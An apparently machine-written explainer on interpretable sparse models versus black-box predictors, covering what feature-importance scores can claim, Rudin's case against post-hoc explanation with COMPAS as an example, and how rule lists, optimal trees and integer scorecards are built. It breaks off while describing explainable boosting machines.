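# Interpretable sparse models versus black-box predictors: how far feature-importance scores can be trusted as explanations

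## Predictive models, black boxes and the claims an importance score can make

A predictive model is a formula that uses the known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known. A hospital might use one to estimate whether a patient with pneumonia will die, or a lender to estimate whether an applicant will repay. Some models fit on an index card. Others add up hundreds of decision trees or pass the inputs through millions of numerical weights, which is too much for a person to follow. Analysts commonly try to make sense of these larger models by computing feature-importance scores, which give each input a number for how much it matters. Critics of this practice prefer models that people can read, at least where the decisions are serious. How far anyone should trust the scores depends first on what "matters" means, and the word has at least three meanings here.

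### Prediction from tables

The data come as a table in which each row is a case, such as one patient. One column holds the outcome, and every other column is a feature, an input variable such as age or heart rate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses "tabular" only for data in which each feature, unlike a single pixel of a photograph, means something on its own.

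In supervised learning, an algorithm searches a class of formulas for one whose outputs are close to the recorded outcomes, as measured by a loss function. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is squared loss, (y − f(x))², where y is the outcome and f(x) is the prediction for a row with features x, so an error of 2 adds four times as much loss as an error of 1. Training error is the average loss on the rows the algorithm learned from, and test error is the average loss on rows the analyst held back. Test error can be much higher than training error, because a flexible formula can fit even the chance patterns in its training rows. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it is the reason to judge a model by its test error.

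For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each. About 11% of the patients died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability, reached an AUC of 0.843. This means that when a patient who died was compared with one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 84% of the time.

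Columns in real tables tend to be related, as waist circumference is to body mass index and age is to the number of past illnesses. The correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two columns can have zero correlation and still be dependent. If X is spread symmetrically around zero, X and X² have zero correlation, although X determines X² completely. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that dependence of any shape can distort an importance score, so correlations near zero do not rule out distortion.

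### Black boxes and models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a score that courts in the United States use to estimate the risk of rearrest, is a black box because its formula is proprietary. A deep neural network is still a black box if its makers publish every weight, because it is too complicated to comprehend.

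An interpretable model has a form constrained so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin and colleagues include this constraint in training. The algorithm minimises the average loss plus C times a penalty for being hard to understand, where the constant C sets how much accuracy the modeller would give up for a simpler model. The right penalty depends on the field. For tables it usually favours sparsity, meaning few features, rules or terms. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, since a classifier that uses only six pixels is no easier to understand. A doctor might care more that the predicted risk never falls as a particular blood value gets worse.

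Interpretability also comes in degrees. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a reader can see how all the variables act jointly to models with only a light constraint, such as a requirement that the prediction rise with one feature. A reader can in principle inspect a linear formula with two hundred terms, but hardly anyone could hold it in mind.

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour using a separate method applied after training. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why a lender's model rated an applicant high-risk. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across the whole dataset. Permutation importance is a global measure of how much shuffling one feature's values across the rows raises the model's error. The Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all orders in which features can be added. It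 is usually local, but analysts often average its absolute value over many rows to rank features globally.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. Rudin points out that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and she finds the term misleading. The two are easy to confuse because, as Molnar and colleagues observe, analysts who interpret a model often want to learn about the process that generated the data.

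### Three claims behind one number

Saying that asthma is an important feature in a pneumonia model could mean that the model's output depends on the asthma column, that knowing about asthma helps to predict who dies, or that asthma itself alters a patient's chance of dying. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make such claims exact by stating what would make each one false.

The claim about the model is false if the formula f does not depend on feature j, meaning that some function g satisfies f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible input x, where x₋ⱼ is all the features except j. Checking this requires no data, but it does require considering inputs that never occur. For example, suppose two columns are exact copies of each other, X1 = X2, and the outcome equals both. The formulas f = x2 and f = ½x1 + ½x2 give identical predictions on every real row, but only the second uses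 x1.

The claim that a feature is uninformative can mean two things. A feature is uninformative on its own if the outcome is statistically independent of it. It is uninformative given the others if, once the other features are known, learning it leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers. She may want to know which ones are associated with the disease, or which ones she has to measure to get the best possible prediction. If two biomarkers associated with the disease duplicate each other, either one adds nothing to the prediction once the other is measured. A feature can also be uninformative on its own but informative given the others. Suppose half of all people carry one gene variant, half carry another,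 the two are independent, and a disease appears exactly when a person has exactly one of them. Then knowing about either variant alone doesn't help predict the disease, but knowing about both determines whether a person has it.

The causal claim is false if intervening in the world to change the feature would not change the distribution of the outcome.

In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often than other patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, this was because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked. A logistic regression trained on such records in the 1990s gave asthma a weight that lowered the predicted risk. Asthma did help the model predict who died, but it does not protect anyone from pneumonia, and without hospital treatment these patients are at much higher risk.

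Small changes to the case leave each claim standing alone.

- **Information only.** Delete the asthma term from the model. The model no longer uses asthma, and asthma is no more protective than before, but the records still show asthmatics dying less often.
- **Use only.** Train a very flexible model on a few hundred patients and include the last digit of the record number. The model may latch on to a chance pattern in that digit, which predicts nothing about new patients and causes nothing. Molnar and colleagues produced this situation on purpose by fitting boosted decision trees to 20 columns of random numbers and a random outcome. The model's predictions depended on a number of the columns, as Shapley-based scores revealed, while permutation importance on test data rated all of them irrelevant.
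- **Causation only.** Suppose every patient in the records received antibiotics. The antibiotics column is constant, so it cannot help to tell survivors from the dead and no model gains by using it. Antibiotics save lives all the same.

In a hospital that sends asthmatics straight to intensive care, having asthma arguably does lower a pneumonia patient's risk, because it triggers that treatment. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes the error to a mismatch between what the model estimated, a patient's chance of surviving with usual inpatient care, and what its users wanted to know, the patient's chance of surviving if sent home. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) makes the general point that a low risk under current care does not guarantee a low risk without it. A causal claim therefore needs to state an intervention, which "asthma is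 important" does not do.

The same problem arises outside medicine. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the documentation of SHAP, a family of methods that computes Shapley values for models, simulates a company that predicts which customers will renew a subscription. Advertising spend and the number of bugs a customer had reported were both among the top three features, and more of either went with a higher predicted chance of renewal. Neither affects renewal in the simulation. Customers who need the product both report more bugs and renew more, and advertising spend was higher for customers who used the product heavily and had upgraded recently. The model was fine for forecasting revenue, but a manager who read the scores as advice would have spent more on advertising without increasing renewals.

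A readable formula does not protect against mistaking predictive features for causes. Molnar and colleagues fitted a five-term linear model to simulated data. The model accounted for 94% of the variance in the outcome, and its coefficients were all close to 0.33 in magnitude, but three of the five features did not cause the outcome.

People need different claims from an importance score depending on what they plan to do. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant refused by a bank with a biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a cancer drug. The applicant needs to know what the bank's formula uses, even if the formula makes little sense. The biologist does not care about any one formula, and would want to know about an informative gene even if the fitted model did not use it.

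Under some conditions the claims do coincide. If chance or an experimenter assigns a feature at random, as in a clinical trial, then Raskutti and colleagues show that the feature is associated with the outcome exactly when it affects the outcome. The step from a model to the data is harder to secure. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, define a feature's intrinsic importance as the rise in the lowest achievable expected loss when the feature is unavailable. Its extrinsic importance is the corresponding rise for models that somebody has actually fitted. Under squared loss the two differ by an exact amount:

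extrinsic − intrinsic = (excess error of the fitted model without the feature) − (excess error of the fitted model with it)

"Excess" here means error above the lowest possible with the same features. So a fitted model is a good guide to the information in the data when both versions of it are close to that minimum, but the importance score itself doesn't show whether they are.

### Two correlated features

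These differences are easy to compute in a small artificial example. Let X1 and X2 be features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Let the outcome be Y = X1 + ε, where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of both features. Ewald and colleagues use nearly the same example, in which X2 is a noisy copy of X1.

Always predicting 0 gives an expected squared error of 2, the variance of Y. The formula f = X1 reduces the error to 1, the lowest possible, because the noise is unpredictable. If X2 is the only feature available, the best linear formula is 0.9·X2, with an error of 2 − 0.9² = 1.19. So X2 is highly informative on its own but adds nothing once X1 is known.

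A model can predict almost as well as the best one while using the features differently. The equal mix f = ½X1 + ½X2 gives X2 as much weight as X1, and its error is ½(X1 − X2) + ε. The difference X1 − X2 has variance 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, so half the difference has variance 0.05. Adding the noise variance of 1 gives an expected squared error of 1.05, barely above the best model's 1.

Whether changing X2 would change Y depends on the causal direction between X1 and X2. If X1 causes X2, changing X2 does nothing to Y. If X2 causes X1, raising X2 by one unit raises X1, and with it Y, by 0.9 on average, even though X2 is useless for prediction once X1 is known. When all the variables are normally distributed, both cases produce exactly the same data, so no score computed from the table can distinguish them.

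The Rashomon set of a model class contains every model in the class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a benchmark, normally the best model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) sets the tolerance as a fixed amount of loss. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) sets it as a proportion, so f belongs if its loss is at most (1 + ε) times the best, where ε now stands for the tolerance. At a tolerance of 5%, the Rashomon set of linear models in X1 and X2 includes f = X1 and the equal mix, but not 0.9·X2.

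## The argument for models that people can read directly

The equal mix from the last example, ½X1 + ½X2, predicts almost the same values as f = X1. Suppose a lender secretly uses f = X1, and an analyst who can see only the inputs and outputs offers the equal mix as an explanation of the lender's formula. The explanation would do well on any test of its predictions, but applicants who believed it would wrongly think that the lender uses X2.

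Errors of this kind are central to Cynthia Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is mainly concerned with decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as refusing parole, and with finding faults in models. For both purposes she wants people to build an interpretable model in the first place. She also argues that on tabular data with meaningful features, such models are usually about as accurate as black boxes.

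### Five objections to explaining a black box

Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. She argues that the imitation must be wrong on some inputs, because if it matched the black box on every input, it would be the same function and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and she concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

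Two models can also produce the same output from different features. Rudin's example is a recidivism model, which predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in all the data she has worked with, so an explanation model could imitate the outputs fairly well with a rule that labels people high-risk because they are black. A judge or defendant who read that rule would be misled into thinking the original model uses race.

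Another explanation might be correct but leave out how the model uses the information. Rudin illustrates this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that a classifier relies on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent example for tabular data, in which a lender tells an applicant only that factors A and B were important. Permutation importance has the same gap, because a high value for debt does not show whether more debt counts for or against the applicant.

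Decision makers often know things that a model's data leave out. COMPAS, the secret risk score from the last section, does not include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Even those who do cannot tell how much weight to give the charge without seeing how much the score already gives to age or past offences. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write that a judge can either ignore the score or follow it more or less as it stands, in which case a supposedly advisory score determines the decision. Defendants cannot see the variables or the scoring logic, but Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, answered that every agency using its instruments can.

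Her remaining objection is that complicated models give people more chances to make mistakes. Someone has to enter all the inputs, and an analyst who suspects a fault has to troubleshoot two models, the black box and its explanation.

### COMPAS and the race coefficient

The best-known attempt to explain COMPAS is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the news organisation ProPublica. It describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated a person medium or high risk rather than low, based on race, age, sex, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later offence, the fitted formula gives an 18%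 chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 26% if he is black. ProPublica reported this difference as "45 percent more likely".

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to recover part of the actual COMPAS formula in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the violence score as a weighted sum in which age had a negative weight. Under that formula, people with no record before their current arrest should have the lowest score at each age, and those scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age. In the Broward data, the lower edge of the scores is curved. For COMPAS's general risk score, it drops by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 but only 0.021 a year after 50. Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope.

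The shape of age's effect matters because black defendants in the data tended to be younger. A regression that gets this effect wrong can make up some of the error by giving weight to race. ProPublica's published table sorts people into three age bands, so Rudin and colleagues aren't quite right that ProPublica assumed a straight line in age. The bands leave a similar problem, though, because the regression treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age.

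A bigger problem is that ProPublica lacked some of COMPAS's inputs, which include answers to questions about work, education and drugs. If those answers differ by race, a regression without them will attribute the difference to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues used four algorithms to predict the rest of the score from age and criminal history, with and without race. With boosted trees, the root-mean-square error on the general score was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. Including race reduced the error for all four algorithms and both scores, by roughly 1.5% to 3%. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. The reduction is what one would expect if race stood in for the missing answers, and the inputs listed in Northpointe's guide do not include race. But this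 can't be confirmed without the formula, which is secret.

In its defence, ProPublica wrote that it had looked for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other variables, and that black defendants tended to score higher than white defendants with similar characteristics. This describes the scores accurately if "similar" means similar on the features in the regression. But the original news story made a stronger claim. It described a test that "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later offences, age and gender, which a regression cannot do without the other COMPAS inputs.

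Neither claim shows whether the score predicts equally well for both groups. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected that a difference in average scores is not in itself bias. They found similar rearrest rates for white and black defendants within each risk category. Among those COMPAS rated medium risk, for instance, 53% of white and 56% of black defendants were arrested again.

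### Data entry and a three-rule alternative

Rudin says COMPAS has more than 130 inputs. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. The 1% is her assumption, and 130 is too high for any single risk score. According to the *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant (Northpointe's trading name), the risk assessment has only six inputs, and most of the 137 items on the form assess what help a person needs. But some inputs combine several answers, and Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score depends on up to 26 items. With 26 items, the same calculation gives 23%. A mistake also need not change the score by much.

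Glenn Rodríguez lost a parole hearing after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form, and he noticed only afterwards. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could point to the wrong answer but could not show that it had affected his score, because he did not have the formula. Readable models do not prevent typing errors. The same paper describes a case in California where someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, transparent scoring system. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial.

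Rudin and colleagues also found people in Broward County who had serious criminal records but the lowest possible COMPAS score, and they suspect that more such errors are the cause. The public records could also be wrong. ProPublica had matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a model that a judge could memorise. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced it with CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules and proves that no other list does better on its training objective. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction:

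1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS lists were right about 66.5% of the time and COMPAS about 66.0%, averaged over ten splits of the Broward data into training and test rows. COMPAS was at a slight disadvantage, because the lists were trained and tested on data from the same county, while COMPAS was built for use in many places. Even so, COMPAS should have clearly beaten a list of three rules if the extra questions in its long questionnaire help to predict arrests.

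The list's flaws are easy to see. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three priors. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using it, and they say its advantage is that it is easy to criticise. The list would not help a judge much with facts outside the data, such as the seriousness of the charge, because its yes-or-no output provides no scale on which to add them. A score sheet that gives points for each fact would be better for that.

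COMPAS is also an awkward example because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

### Manhole fires in New York

Rudin traces her interest in readable models to a project on New York City's power grid, which she joined in 2007. Her team had to predict manhole fires and explosions from messy data: trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, cable records dating back to the nineteenth century and results from a new inspection programme. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls that complex methods such as boosting did not improve on logistic regression. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%.

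Showing the models to the power company's engineers improved the predictions. The engineers could read a logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and drop false assumptions about how the data had been produced. The team then processed the data again and refitted the models. After several rounds, the most accurate predictors were sparse models whose features were meaningful to the engineers. A benchmark that tests every algorithm on the same fixed dataset would not measure this gain.

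The story makes it plausible that readability can raise accuracy, but it is Rudin's own recollection, and she gives no figure for the improvement. She also reports no comparison with engineers who had a black box and importance scores, and who might have found some of the same faults. Rudin concedes that either an interpretable model or an explained black box would have revealed one such fault, in a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" on the image, which marked the type of equipment.

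### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's proof applies to explanations that are themselves models and stand in for the black box on every input. Many explanations are not such models. Suppose that shuffling the income column raises a model's error rate from 20% to 25%. This fact is a true but partial summary of the model, and it cannot replace the model because it makes no predictions.

A counterfactual explanation, such as telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, can also be exactly right. Rudin objects to these explanations too, but for a different reason. Another change, such as a better-paid job, might be easier for this applicant, and the lender doesn't know which she would prefer, so the explanation is less useful to her.

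Her argument that an imperfect imitation of a black box is reason to distrust the black box itself is also weak. Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on the case at hand. The main reason to trust a model's predictions is its low error on new cases, which an analyst can measure without any explanation.

Partial summaries have sometimes been enough to expose serious faults. Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University made this point in the exchange over COMPAS, citing a health-insurance study in which very simple statistics revealed obvious unfairness. Rudin and colleagues replied that people need readable models for other reasons, such as to catch typing errors, ensure due process and take account of outside facts.

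Two parts of the argument hold up. A close imitation of a black box does not show which features the black box uses, as with the lender at the start, and a true summary may omit the one thing its reader needs. For the first problem, Rudin suggests calling these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which imply less than "explanations". The new terms would not have helped Rodríguez, who needed to recalculate his score with one answer corrected. But he could have done that with any model whose software was public, even one with a thousand trees. The judge's problem is harder to solve without a small model, because she has to see how much each fact counts before she can weigh a new one against them.

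Rudin and colleagues (2024) give another reason to replace a black box instead of simplifying it. A simple imitation of an already chosen complex model will generally lose some fidelity to it, whereas a simple model fitted directly to noisy outcomes often loses no accuracy. If they are right, an organisation that buys a black box and then an explanation for it may be accepting an error it could have avoided.

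### The policy proposal

When Rudin wrote, European data protection law was moving towards a "right to an explanation", but she complained that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. She proposed instead that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as a form of false advertising. She expected this rule to keep companies from selling secret recidivism models, and possibly credit scores, but warned that applying it too broadly could discourage industry from work that benefits society.

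Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A ban depends on somebody knowing that a good readable model exists, and a regulator may lack the expertise and computing time to find one. A duty to report has the practical advantage of making the seller do the search, although a seller with a product to protect has little reason to search hard.

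By 2024 Rudin and colleagues were calling for interpretable models as the default in many high-stakes decisions. They made exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, tasks where nobody needs a reason for the output (such as outlining organs in a medical scan), and cases where building an interpretable model is impractical. In her 2025 essay, Rudin again recommends interpretable models for prediction and writes that they could be used for very high-stakes decisions where black boxes could not.

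Rudin's original proposal still has supporters outside her group. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who repeats her argument that explanations must sometimes be wrong. Kayser-Bril thinks lawmakers could well require interpretable models, at least where they perform as well as black boxes. He sees the obstacle as commercial, since nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin had anticipated this problem and suggested paying developers a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public.

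Neither of them says how close two models must be to count as equal. This hardly matters for the Broward data, because the rule lists scored half a percentage point higher. If they had scored half a point lower, a court would have had to decide whether the difference justified using a secret formula.

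## How sparse and additive models are built

Testing whether a black-box model outperforms an interpretable one by half a point requires first finding a good interpretable model. The main families of interpretable models differ in how they penalize complexity during training, and this choice largely determines how long the search takes. If the penalty is on the total size of a formula's coefficients, a laptop can solve the training problem in moments. Penalizing the number of features, rules or leaves is closer to what a reader cares about, but finding the best model can then take minutes or hours.

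### Linear models and the lasso

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results: f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. People usually read it one coefficient at a time, so *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) measures its complexity by the number of nonzero coefficients. Finding the best model with exactly ten features is a large search, since a table with 100 features, for example, has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten.

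The lasso avoids this search by penalising the size of the coefficients instead of their number. It minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where n is the number of rows and λ is a constant, which analysts usually choose by trying several values on held-out rows. For yes-or-no outcomes, a loss suited to probabilities replaces the squared error. The objective is convex, which means that it has no false minimum in which a search could get stuck, and standard software minimises it quickly.

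The lasso penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero. For example, when the features are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, the lasso moves each ordinary least squares coefficient towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.3, a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.65, and a coefficient of 0.1 becomes 0. A penalty on the squared coefficients would instead divide each of them by 1 + λ, so none would reach zero.

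But the lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. To drop a feature with a coefficient of 0.3, λ has to be at least 0.6, which cuts the coefficient of 0.8 to 0.5. A flat penalty of 0.1 per feature would drop the weaker feature, because losing it adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the error, and keep the other at 0.8. Rudin and colleagues warn that the shrinkage bias is strong in very sparse models, where λ must be large. Analysts can refit the model on the selected features without the penalty, but this doesn't change which features were selected, and that selection becomes less stable when features are correlated.

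### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. Each path of answers ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. CART, a standard method since the 1980s, builds trees greedily. It finds the question that best separates the outcomes, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Afterwards it prunes branches that add little, but it never replaces an early question with a different one.

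This works badly when questions are useful only in combination. In the earlier example, people have a disease if and only if they carry exactly one of two gene variants. A question about either variant alone produces two groups in which half the people are sick. CART gains nothing from either question alone, so it may start with an irrelevant column that shows a slight pattern by chance. Yet a tree that uses both questions needs only four leaves to classify everyone correctly.

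Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present GOSDT, an algorithm that optimises the whole tree at once. In its basic form, it minimises the share of training rows that the tree misclassifies, plus λ times the number of leaves. Rudin and colleagues compare CART and GOSDT on Monk 2, a classic test dataset. CART's tree had 16 leaves and classified 69.4% of test rows correctly, while GOSDT's had 9 leaves and classified 73.2% correctly. The dataset favours GOSDT because Monk 2 is an artificial puzzle in which the outcome depends on how many of six features take a particular value, and CART's greedy splitting handles such patterns poorly.

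CORELS, which produced the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, uses the same kind of objective, with a penalty for each rule instead of each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects mistakes on more than 1% of the rows. Trying every list is impractical, since 100 candidate rules can form about 9 billion lists of five.

CORELS can skip most of the possible rule lists because later rules in a list cannot correct mistakes made by earlier ones. The error from a list's first few rules, plus the penalty for those rules, is therefore a lower bound on the objective of every list that begins with them. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule, and the best complete list found so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of the rows, so its objective is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of all rows, every list that begins with them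 has an objective of at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37. CORELS discards all of those lists without examining the rest of their rules, a method called branch and bound.

Angelino and colleagues derive further bounds that shrink the search:

- At λ = 0.01 the best list has at most 50 rules, because always predicting the more common outcome costs at most 0.5.
- Each rule in the best list must decide the prediction for at least 1% of the rows. Otherwise, deleting it would save more than it cost.
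- When two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, they leave the same rows undecided, so CORELS needs to keep only the more accurate one.

Once CORELS has examined or ruled out every list, the best one it has found is provably optimal. On the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried, it generally found that list within seconds but needed about ten minutes to complete the proof.

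Trees are harder to optimise because both sides of every split can be split again. GOSDT treats finding the best tree for each group of rows as a separate problem. Different sequences of splits can lead to the same group, and GOSDT solves it only once. For each group, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best tree's loss, which is its errors plus a penalty for each leaf. The upper bound starts as the loss of a single leaf that predicts the group's most common outcome. The lower bound starts as the penalty for one leaf plus the errors no tree could avoid, which occur when rows with identical features have different outcomes. As GOSDT tries splits, the bounds move closer together, and it discards any split that cannot beat the best option found so far. An analyst who stops the search early still learns how far the current tree could be from the best one.

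"Optimal" here refers to the training objective, so an optimal tree can still do worse on new cases than some other tree. The proof also covers only the questions or rules that the analyst supplied. If CART, a greedy method, produces a poor tree, the analyst can't tell whether small trees are unsuited to the data or CART missed a good one. Within these limits, a proof of optimality rules out a missed tree. A regulator could use such a proof to apply Rudin's proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes, although it wouldn't cover other kinds of readable model.

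The main obstacle is computing time, which often grows exponentially with the number of features. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for finding an optimal tree in about ten minutes at thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no features. Numerical features quickly reach this limit because GOSDT considers a threshold between every two neighbouring values. An age column with 70 different ages becomes 69 yes-or-no features.

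One common shortcut skips thresholds between neighbouring rows that have the same outcome. Lin and colleagues proved that this can exclude the best tree by constructing an example in which the highest possible training accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead trains a boosted-tree model first and uses it to guess, among other things, which thresholds are worth trying. On the COMPAS data and a credit dataset, GOSDT with these guesses generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial product for optimal trees. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a bad guess can remove the best tree from the search.

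### Scorecards with whole-number points

A scoring system gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Such cards go back at least to a 1928 model of parole violations, and they remain common in medicine because a doctor can use one without a computer. Experts have often chosen the points by hand, as a panel did for CHADS₂, a card for stroke risk. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe an algorithm called RiskSLIM that learns the points from data. It minimises

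average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of features used)

and allows only small whole-number points, such as −5 to 5. The logistic loss for a case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A predicted risk of 73.1% costs 0.31 if the event occurs and 1.31 if it does not.

Ustun and Rudin's card for breast cancer, learned from data on 961 mammograms, has five lines:

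| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Irregular shape | +1 |
| Age 60 or over | +1 |
| Oval shape | −1 |
| Obscured margin | −1 |
| Circumscribed margin | −2 |

The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). A 67-year-old woman whose mammogram shows an irregularly shaped mass with an obscured margin gets 1 point for age, 1 for shape and −1 for the margin, a total of 1. Her predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or 73.1%. If the margin were circumscribed, meaning sharply outlined, her total would be 0 and her risk 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of cancer by e, about 2.7.

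On held-out cases, the predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 5 percentage points on average. The predicted risks would be far too high for women at routine screening, because 46% of the cases in this dataset were cancers.

The usual way to learn a card is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients, but rounding can badly damage the model. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients of 5.3 and 6.1 followed by many between 0.05 and 0.31. Rounding sets all the small ones to zero, even if together they carry a lot of information. In one of Ustun and Rudin's tests, on predicting who would open a bank account after a marketing call, rounding removed every feature, so the card gave everyone a risk of 11.9%. Multiplying the coefficients by a constant before rounding keeps more features but distorts the probabilities. For example, tripling every point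 value on the mammogram card would raise the woman's total to 3 and her predicted risk to 95%, although the card would still rank patients in the same order.

RiskSLIM avoids rounding by searching scorecards with whole-number points directly. The logistic loss is convex, so a plane tangent to its graph never rises above it. RiskSLIM approximates the loss at each point by the highest of many such planes. This approximation is quick to compute and never exceeds the loss, so it can serve as the lower bound in a branch-and-bound search. With a limit of five features and 20 minutes, RiskSLIM proved its scorecard optimal on two of six datasets. On the other four, the gap between the scorecard's objective and the lower bound ranged from 3.5% to 27.8%.

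Careful rounding can come close to RiskSLIM's direct search. Ustun and Rudin rounded 1,100 different regressions, adjusted the points to reduce the loss, and kept the best card. Its AUC was within 0.003 of RiskSLIM's on four of the six datasets. RiskSLIM has a clearer advantage when a card must meet extra requirements. For a card that predicts seizures in intensive care, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital and their collaborators wanted at most six features, each with a sign that agreed with medical knowledge. RiskSLIM can include such conditions in its search, whereas rounding may break them.

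### Adding up curves

A scorecard treats a patient of 60 like one of 90 but gives a patient of 59 one point less. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with a curve for each feature. For a yes-or-no outcome it has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where p is the predicted probability and each f is a curve that depends on one feature. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. Older software fits smooth curves by backfitting, in which it repeatedly adjusts each curve to whatever the others leave unexplained. Smooth curves can miss sudden jumps in the data.

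An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from small decision trees. Training starts with flat curves and proceeds roughly like this:

1. Compute the errors of the current model.
2. Fit a very small tree to those errors, using only the first feature.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve.
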